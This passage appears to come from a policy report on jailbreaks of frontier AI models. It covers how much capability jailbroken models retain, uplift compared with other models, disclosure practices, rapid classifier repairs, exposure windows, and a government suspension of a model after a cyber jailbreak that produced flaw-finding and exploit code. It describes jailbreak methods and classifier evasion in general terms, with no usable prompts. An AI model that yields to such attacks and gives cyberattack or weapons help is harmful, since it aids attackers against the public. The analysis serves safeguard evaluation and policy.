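The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak method. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of school mathematics problems right. One attack cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while others barely reduced it. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Attacks with higher success rates did not necessarily cause smaller losses, and larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

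A year later, Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion about stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when the researchers let it reason for as long as possible.

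The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why only one of them found that stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the attacks that reduced performance most had another model reword the request. Most of the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' later study disguise the text with a code, and weaker Claude models often failed because they could not decode it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted only the best result, to imitate an attacker who refines the method. An attacker who cannot recognise a correct answer would have to refine the method on questions with known answers.

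The risk of misuse depends more on what the jailbroken model can still do than on the percentage it has lost. Even after a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better on all five sets of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. AISI's automated method from February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers, so the average loss of 7.7% mainly reflects attacks that the deployed system would have blocked.

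Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a longer task, in which the model acted on its own, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Small losses add up over many steps. If a model completes each step correctly 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row. Reducing its accuracy by 7.7% at each step would lower that chance to 7%.

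Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Their result reflects poorly on Anthropic's own safeguards, which makes it more credible. A company could still count a loss of capability it had measured for a particular jailbreak and task, but it should expect attackers to look for a method that avoids the loss.

### Could the attacker use another model?

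A jailbreak adds no uplift if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2.5% with a freely available model and 3% with a jailbroken leading model. The jailbreak's uplift is 0.5 percentage points, and the total uplift from AI is 2 points. If a free model later raises the attacker's chance to 3%, the jailbreak's uplift falls to zero, even though the attacker has become more dangerous without it. Low uplift from a jailbreak can therefore mean that even an effective safeguard protects very little, because the attacker can get similar help from a free model.

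Anthropic used this comparison to argue that the jailbreak behind Claude Fable 5's suspension was minor. The jailbreak had led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak had added little up to that point, but weaker evidence about what the same method would have produced on harder targets.

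The open-weight model that scored worst in Scale AI's cyberattack test gave harmful help on 44% of the prompts, while every leading closed model stayed under 16%. On the prompts the open model answered, jailbreaking a closed model would add only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Oathout and colleagues judge quality by what the user still has to supply. A user who receives working code only has to choose a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

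Jailbreaks add the most risk of misuse on tasks that leading models refuse and weaker models cannot do. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) collects two sets of questions that meet both conditions. A company could use them to check whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new, but it would have to repeat the test whenever someone released a better open-weight model. The test should also include other closed models, since FAR.AI's results show that some are far easier to jailbreak than others.

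### Do skill and intent coincide?

Finding a jailbreak and carrying out an attack take different skills, and Anthropic's draft severity scale scores them separately. One score covers whether the model's output would help a cybersecurity expert or only a novice, and another covers how much skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak.

Making jailbreaks difficult to find offers a lot of protection if few people have both the skill to find one and the intent to cause harm. Suppose a model has 100 million users. One in 100,000, or 1,000 people, would seriously try to cause mass harm, and one in 10,000 users could find a jailbreak. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of users with both is 0.1. Publishing the jailbreak removes the need for skill. If half of the 1,000 could follow the published instructions, 500 people intent on mass harm could jailbreak the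 model.

Organised groups can also bring skill and intent together by recruiting or training people. The best evidence comes from a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. The study rests mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026). They said that foreign operatives had trained them to use chatbots, on laptops with software to hide their location and encrypt their data (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026), a podcast about the fieldwork, lists uses including weapons design, tactics and technical support.

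Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that the group's training reportedly included jailbreaking techniques and that some former members said they would have been willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Former members' accounts make it unsafe to assume that violent people will lack the skill to get past a safeguard, though they cannot establish how much better the group's attacks became or whether it could have managed with a manual. A company should treat an organised group as a separate class of attacker that is more likely to obtain a jailbreak than the average novice.

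### How jailbreaks spread

A research group can describe the idea behind a jailbreak without publishing a prompt that anyone could copy. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes a severity assessment that includes this difference. The risk is low when only one sophisticated team can reproduce the method. It rises when less capable groups share the method, and again when someone publishes a ready-made prompt.

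Publishing a jailbreak does not guarantee that attackers can use it. Stevens writes in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that many early prompts in circulation were unverified and often failed. If publication gave scientists and novices in the hypothetical example a 10% chance of getting a working jailbreak instead of 90%, the added harm would be $34 million a year, and the safeguard would still remove 87% of it. A company should have people without jailbreaking experience try a published jailbreak before assuming that everyone can use it.

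Poor reporting channels make people more likely to publish jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

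At OpenAI and Anthropic, the non-disclosure agreements for biological and chemical jailbreaks still apply after the jailbreak is fixed, and many jailbreakers publish on social media instead. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets people tell other affected companies. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms. Their safety argument is that someone with no workable way to report a jailbreak privately has more reason to publish it before the company can fix it, and this does not depend on whether the authors benefit.

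Clymer and colleagues account for the publication of jailbreaks by continuing the red-teaming after release. The testers have the same resources as a novice attacker and may search social media and criminal markets for jailbreaks. When a working method appears online, the testers should take less time to evade the safeguards, and the estimated risk should rise.

### Detecting and repairing a jailbreak

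A company can notice a jailbreak when someone reports it, when the attacker triggers a classifier while searching for one, or when a later review finds a harmful answer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. Staff review the most serious cases and may report the user to the police. These measures reduce g, the chance that an attacker gets a working jailbreak before the company steps in.

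The more answers an attacker needs, the more likely the company is to notice the misuse. If later review catches 2% of successful uses, a company has an 87% chance of catching someone who needs 100 answers and a 2% chance of catching someone who needs one. This assumes each use is equally likely to be caught. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that look harmless one at a time, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* recommends defences that track patterns across requests.

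In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could block variants of a jailbreak after seeing a single example. They took six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each and trained a classifier on them. Averaged over three target models, attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than one-240th as often as before, and new variants less than one-15th as often. The classifier refused few additional harmless requests. Without the imitations, the average success rate after the repair was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

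A 15-fold reduction is useful, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If a variant's chance of success fell from 60% to 4% per attempt, the attacker would need an average of 25 attempts instead of about two, and each failure would give the company another chance to notice. The researchers also chose their variants in advance, whereas real attackers would revise theirs after seeing the new classifier. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who knew how the repair worked might design around it. AISI expected to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

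Clymer and colleagues propose a more demanding test of repairs. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the company gives each of several testers a different edited version of it. The company then makes its usual repair and measures how long each tester takes to get more answers. That time could replace the original search time in the risk estimate for attackers who start from a known jailbreak.

### The exposure window

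The exposure window is the time between the first working use of a jailbreak and when the company blocks it. It includes any time before the company notices, so it can be much longer than the repair. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI statement, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and that its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. If a criminal had started using them a month before CAISI found them, the exposure window would have been more than a month despite the quick repair.

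Suppose attackers begin a new search after every repair. If finding a jailbreak takes an average of F days and it then works for W days, attackers have a working jailbreak for

W / (F + W)

of the time. The table applies this to the earlier example. It assumes that attackers publish each jailbreak at once and that harm is proportional to the time it stays open.

| Time to find | Exposure window | Share of time with a working jailbreak | Added harm a year |
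|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 50% | $124 million |
| 3 weeks | 12 hours | 2.3% | $19 million |
| 3 weeks | 90 days | 81% | $192 million |
| 6 weeks | 90 days | 68% | $164 million |

If a jailbreak takes three weeks to find, closing it in 12 hours instead of 90 days cuts the added harm by about 90%. Doubling the search time to six weeks while leaving each jailbreak open for 90 days cuts it by only 15%. Fast repair is less effective when the next jailbreak is easy to find, as the first row shows, so a company should report both the search time and the repair time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the repair time for each model. That would help, but outsiders would also need an estimate of how long people had used the jailbreak before anyone reported it.

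Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to turn the model's answers into a successful attack. Their hypothetical company promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and it would be far too long if attackers could cause the harm within days.

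### Cyberattacks and weapons information

A company has time to interrupt a cyberattack that depends on its model working for hours or days. Oathout and colleagues cite a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, so cutting off access partway through could have deprived the group of most of its labour.

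Sustained use can also require a better jailbreak. CNAS notes that AISI broke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the method to long tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The time to the first harmful answer therefore understates the work needed for a cyberattack that involves such tasks, though an attacker who needs only one piece of information can stop at that answer.

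Some cyber harms do not require sustained access to a model. An attacker who gets a model to reveal one serious flaw in widely used software could exploit that flaw after losing access. Anthropic's draft scale therefore allows a higher severity rating for a single dangerous output, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

Attackers seeking weapons information similarly differ in how much help they need. A trained scientist who lacks one fact may need a single answer, while a novice may need months of help with problems as they arise. At two useful requests a day, the novice would get one of the 120 answers in the earlier example during a 12-hour exposure window. The novice could use the window to ask many questions in advance, but could not ask about experiments that fail later.

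When an attacker needs only one answer, harm is no longer proportional to the time a jailbreak stays open. If the 212 attempts in the earlier example were spread evenly over the year, an average of only about 0.3 would begin during a 12-hour window. But if a tenth of those attackers were watching for a jailbreak and saw it in time, 21 would get their answer before the repair. To stop these attackers, the company has to rely on making the first jailbreak hard to find and blocking the answer before the model delivers it.

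## When should a single jailbreak stop or reverse a release?

Developers and governments usually have to respond to a new jailbreak before anyone knows how serious it is. In June 2026, the US government responded to one by restricting Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could produce everything the jailbreak had revealed. FAR.AI, AISI and OpenAI have different rules for how much a single success like this one should count against a safeguard.

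### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep that ability from the public, and Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

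Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

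Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group had more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before release.

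### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

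The 99% rate applies to one technique. Peng and colleagues' experiments with rapid repairs suggest that the rate would be lower for new variants, for which Anthropic did not publish a figure.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws Fable 5 found in Amazon's report, so someone looking for those flaws might still get them unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request. The repair mainly protects against people finding harder flaws that only Fable 5 could uncover, and nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique would have reached those.

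Anthropic says that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. Even a low rate would affect many people. Suppose users send ten million coding requests a day, the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of them, and 100 requests a day use Amazon's technique. The classifier would stop 99 of those 100 and block an extra 50,000 harmless requests, or about 500 for each attack it stopped. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes each mistake less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

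### The two positions

Anthropic argued that its safeguards had worked as intended. Its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely. It planned to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and use monitoring to shut down any that succeeded. It described the flaws the new jailbreak revealed as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that almost no company could release a new model if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

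The government cited national security, and Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. The strongest argument for acting quickly is the underlying model's hacking ability, which Anthropic itself described as better than almost any human expert's. If a simple technique could unlock that ability, the first few flaws researchers found with it would be a poor guide to the damage it could do.

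Both sides accepted that a government might sometimes have to block a model. Two days before the directive, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks. In its response to the directive, Anthropic objected to the evidence and to the lack of a transparent legal process.

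Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad for other reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer aim than fixing a jailbreak. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decision to issue the order rested on the technical evidence alone.

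### How much a narrow jailbreak proves

A narrow jailbreak proves that the safeguards missed one kind of request. Whether they would miss others depends partly on why the method worked. Anthropic describes this jailbreak as essentially asking the model to fix any flaws in a particular codebase. Anthropic placed that request inside the classifiers' safety margin because it is ordinary defensive work. But an attacker would need little skill to think of it.

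Anthropic's draft severity scale separately scores how much new capability a jailbreak provides, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on new capability and quite high on ease of use and ease of discovery. Breadth was the hardest to judge on 12 June, because a method can look narrow when few people have tried it on other targets.

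A short test could have reduced that uncertainty. If experts had tried the technique on 20 serious hacking tasks and it had failed on all of them, they could have been 95% confident that it worked on no more than about 14% of such tasks. With 60 failures in 60 tasks, the limit would have been about 5%. These figures assume the tasks are a fair sample of what attackers want to do. Even so, the test would have addressed the government's concern much more directly than another argument about the original flaws.

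The thousands of hours of earlier testing are weaker evidence here than they sound, because Anthropic did not give an exact total and an exceptional tester might need far less time than the average one. According to CNAS, AISI's experts jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours. Skilled people could therefore have been making quick progress even though there was no universal jailbreak on 12 June.

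### Does it matter that other models give the same help?

If an attacker can get the same flaws from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 does little to stop them. Anthropic's comparison also included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that a US directive could not take off the market. This argument is strong for the specific output in Amazon's report.

However, companies can use availability elsewhere to excuse too much. Suppose two companies sell models that give the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, so both stay on sale, even though withdrawing both would cut off the attacker. Availability elsewhere is a good reason not to punish one company alone, but it justifies leaving both models on sale only if the attacker has a source that can't be withdrawn, such as an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

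The comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A government worried about Mythos 5's special abilities would want to know whether the same technique worked on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do.

### What nobody could know on 12 June

On the evening of the directive, the government had given Anthropic only a verbal account of the jailbreak, and Anthropic was relying on a report that it believed had prompted the order. It had found that GPT-5.5 could match the capability described in that report, but the fuller comparison with other models came later. Pliny the Liberator had also claimed a jailbreak within 48 hours of the launch, which Anthropic disputed. Officials who had just read Amazon's report could not have known how well the technique would work on harder targets or how many other people had found it.

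Anthropic could more easily check whether anyone had already misused the technique. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been public for only three days, so the records should have covered the whole period since launch.

The order should not be judged by tests that Anthropic finished afterwards. Because the model had such strong hacking abilities, it would have been reasonable to suspend it for a day or two while experts tried the technique on harder tasks. The remaining two and a half weeks need more justification, since nobody has published evidence from that period that the technique could be used for anything worse.

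The order was also poorly matched to the threat. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, while the suspension took the model away from people writing essays or analysing spreadsheets. Restricting cybersecurity requests for all users would have addressed the stated danger more directly.

### A minimum that every model should meet

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids some of these disputes because it requires only that a model resist well-known, low-effort attacks. Timm and colleagues define the standard as having reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. The evidence comes from FAR.AI's 67 techniques and combinations of them.

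The reasoning is that several companies already use, and have publicly described, defences that stop these attacks. If a cheap automated search can find a jailbreak, the developer could have run the same search and blocked it first. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the model's inputs, reasoning and answers, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

Failing the standard is therefore strong evidence that a model isn't ready. Passing proves much less, because version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. If an expert succeeds by combining techniques on the list, that counts against the model, because it shows a gap in the defences that other companies have closed, but a new attack invented by studying the model's refusals doesn't count.

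FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but it tested the model in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the results don't show how the original version would have done. The standard also wouldn't have settled the argument over Amazon's technique, because FAR.AI's requests either state a harmful aim or have little legitimate use, whereas finding and fixing flaws is normal work for a programmer.

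The comparison between companies is still awkward for the government. In mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, customers could use Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though FAR.AI could find universal jailbreaks for either at an average cost of less than $300. Those models may have been less dangerous once jailbroken, since they were not known for hacking ability like Mythos 5's. But if ease of jailbreaking were the main reason for recalls, they would have been better candidates than Fable 5.

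### Requirements that name the attacker

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* presents a more flexible approach from the institute's 2025 paper on evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer first writes down what its safeguards must prevent, preferably with its assumptions and the attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards that will meet this requirement, including measures that keep attackers from getting an account, measures that block harmful use once they have one, and maintenance that keeps both working.

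Next, the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. AISI wants outside organisations either to collect some of this evidence or to review the developer's. The developer also plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks can invalidate old results. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are good enough, and ideally publishes a version of its reasoning.

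How much an expert's success matters depends on the original requirement. An example from the AI Security Institute (AISI) converts a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. Taken literally, that requirement would be violated if even one user succeeded, and no current model would meet it. A requirement limited to novices with $30,000, like the attackers in Clymer and colleagues' example, would still be met if AISI's own experts succeeded, as long as novices could not get their method. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents Clymer and colleagues' example as a way to turn test results into decisions.

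Under this approach, Amazon's finding would have counted against Fable 5 only if Anthropic had promised to block that kind of request from every user. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and a narrow jailbreak was consistent with that aim. The weakness of this approach is that developers write their own requirements, so a developer that expects to fail a demanding test can promise less. Outside reviewers therefore need to judge the requirement as well as the evidence.

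### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs strong safeguards even during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

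The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the safeguards and the checks on how well they work, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

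An expert's success is one piece of evidence in this process and doesn't automatically stop or reverse a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 although AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. A rule that blocked release after any expert success would have stopped it. The phrase "sufficiently minimised" allows for sensible judgement about who could reproduce the expert's work, but a company that wants to launch can also use it to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

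Safety cases are meant to make that judgement easier to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Those guidelines cover training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the account of its safeguards to release.

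According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI says it delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they had not yet met its safety standards.

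In a safety case, the importance of an expert's jailbreak would depend on the claim it contradicts. If the company claims that nobody can find a universal jailbreak, a single one disproves the claim. If it claims that skilled people need several weeks to find one and that it can block one within a day, a success after a month of work is consistent with that claim, but a success in ten minutes would undermine it. So would a fix that failed against the next variant.

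### Anthropic's pause in November

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the pause among several voluntary measures, and CyberScoop quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

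The pause reflects a general weakness in the classifiers, whereas the June suspension followed a report of one technique. The reasoning behind the pause also explains why a safeguard can be good enough for one model and too weak for the next. If a new model doubles the help that a successful attacker gets, the company has to halve the chance of a successful jailbreak to keep the added harm the same. Anthropic's automated red-teamer, Anvil, had got past its cyber safeguards in every combination of task and model tried, which may help explain the company's caution.

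The quoted passage gives no numerical standard, so outsiders cannot use it to tell when the classifiers are good enough. They may have other ways to check, since Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have. Amodei also wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and CyberScoop reports that he suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is necessary. That would address Anthropic's complaint in June about the lack of a clear process, provided the centre had to publish its reasons.

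The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than one might expect. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and the share price is a poor measure of what users lose by waiting. But a delay before release spares customers the disruption of suddenly losing a model they have built into their work.

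### Weighing the two mistakes

A company or government can make a mistake in either direction. If it leaves a seriously broken model available, attackers may get answers that nobody can take back. If it withdraws a model whose jailbreaks add little harm, everyone else loses a useful tool. Suspending the model is worthwhile while

q × H > C,

where q is the chance that the jailbreak is serious, H is the expected harm from leaving a serious one open for a day, and C is the cost of a day without the model.

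Suppose H is $500 million and C is $20 million. Suspension is worthwhile if q is above 4%. An official who has just received a credible report of a simple technique might put q at 10% and suspend the model. If two days of testing reduce q to 1%, the official should restore it. By the same rule, a narrower restriction is better where one would work. If blocking only cybersecurity requests prevented the same harm for $2 million a day, it would be worthwhile at any q above 0.4%.

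Blocking too much also harms security. Defenders use AI models to find flaws before criminals do, and a classifier that cannot tell defenders from criminals slows both. In the earlier illustration, the new classifier wrongly blocked 50,000 requests a day. If one in 1,000 of those would have uncovered a real flaw, 50 flaws a day would go unfixed for longer, unless Opus 4.8 or another model found them. Attackers using less protected models could find them first.

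A company can justify more false alarms from a biological weapons classifier than from a cybersecurity classifier. Most users never need the information that the biological classifier blocks, and one answer may be enough to help a trained scientist. The company should also demand much stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights, because it can never reverse that release.

Anthropic's draft severity scale would match the response to the jailbreak's severity. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. The table applies this idea to new and existing models.

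| What testers have found | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak that gives only help available from weaker models | Go ahead and repair it | Repair it without interrupting service |
| A narrow jailbreak that gives dangerous help available nowhere else | Wait for a repair | Block that kind of request during the repair |
| A private universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find | Go ahead only if monitoring and repair can contain the next one | Repair it and search for past misuse |
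| A universal jailbreak that is public or takes little effort | Wait for a repair that survives new attacks | Suspend the dangerous abilities at once, or the whole model if they cannot be separated |

When a single answer is enough to enable the harm, the third case should also stop a release, since monitoring may come too late. A short suspension can make sense in any of these cases when the severity is unknown, but whoever orders it should set a deadline and say what evidence would end it.

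Without those limits, minor jailbreaks could keep a model unavailable for much of the year. Suppose researchers find a narrow jailbreak 30 days after each return to service, and each one leads to another 19 days offline, as in June. Customers would be without the model for 19 of every 49 days, or 39% of the time.

Automatic recalls would also discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks. A developer that could lose its main product over a minor finding would have a reason to hire weaker testers or restrict what they could report. Rivals would have a reason to search for narrow jailbreaks and report them straight to the government. If recalls depended on severity, and an independent body had to assess it within days, a company would risk less by inviting the best experts to attack its model.
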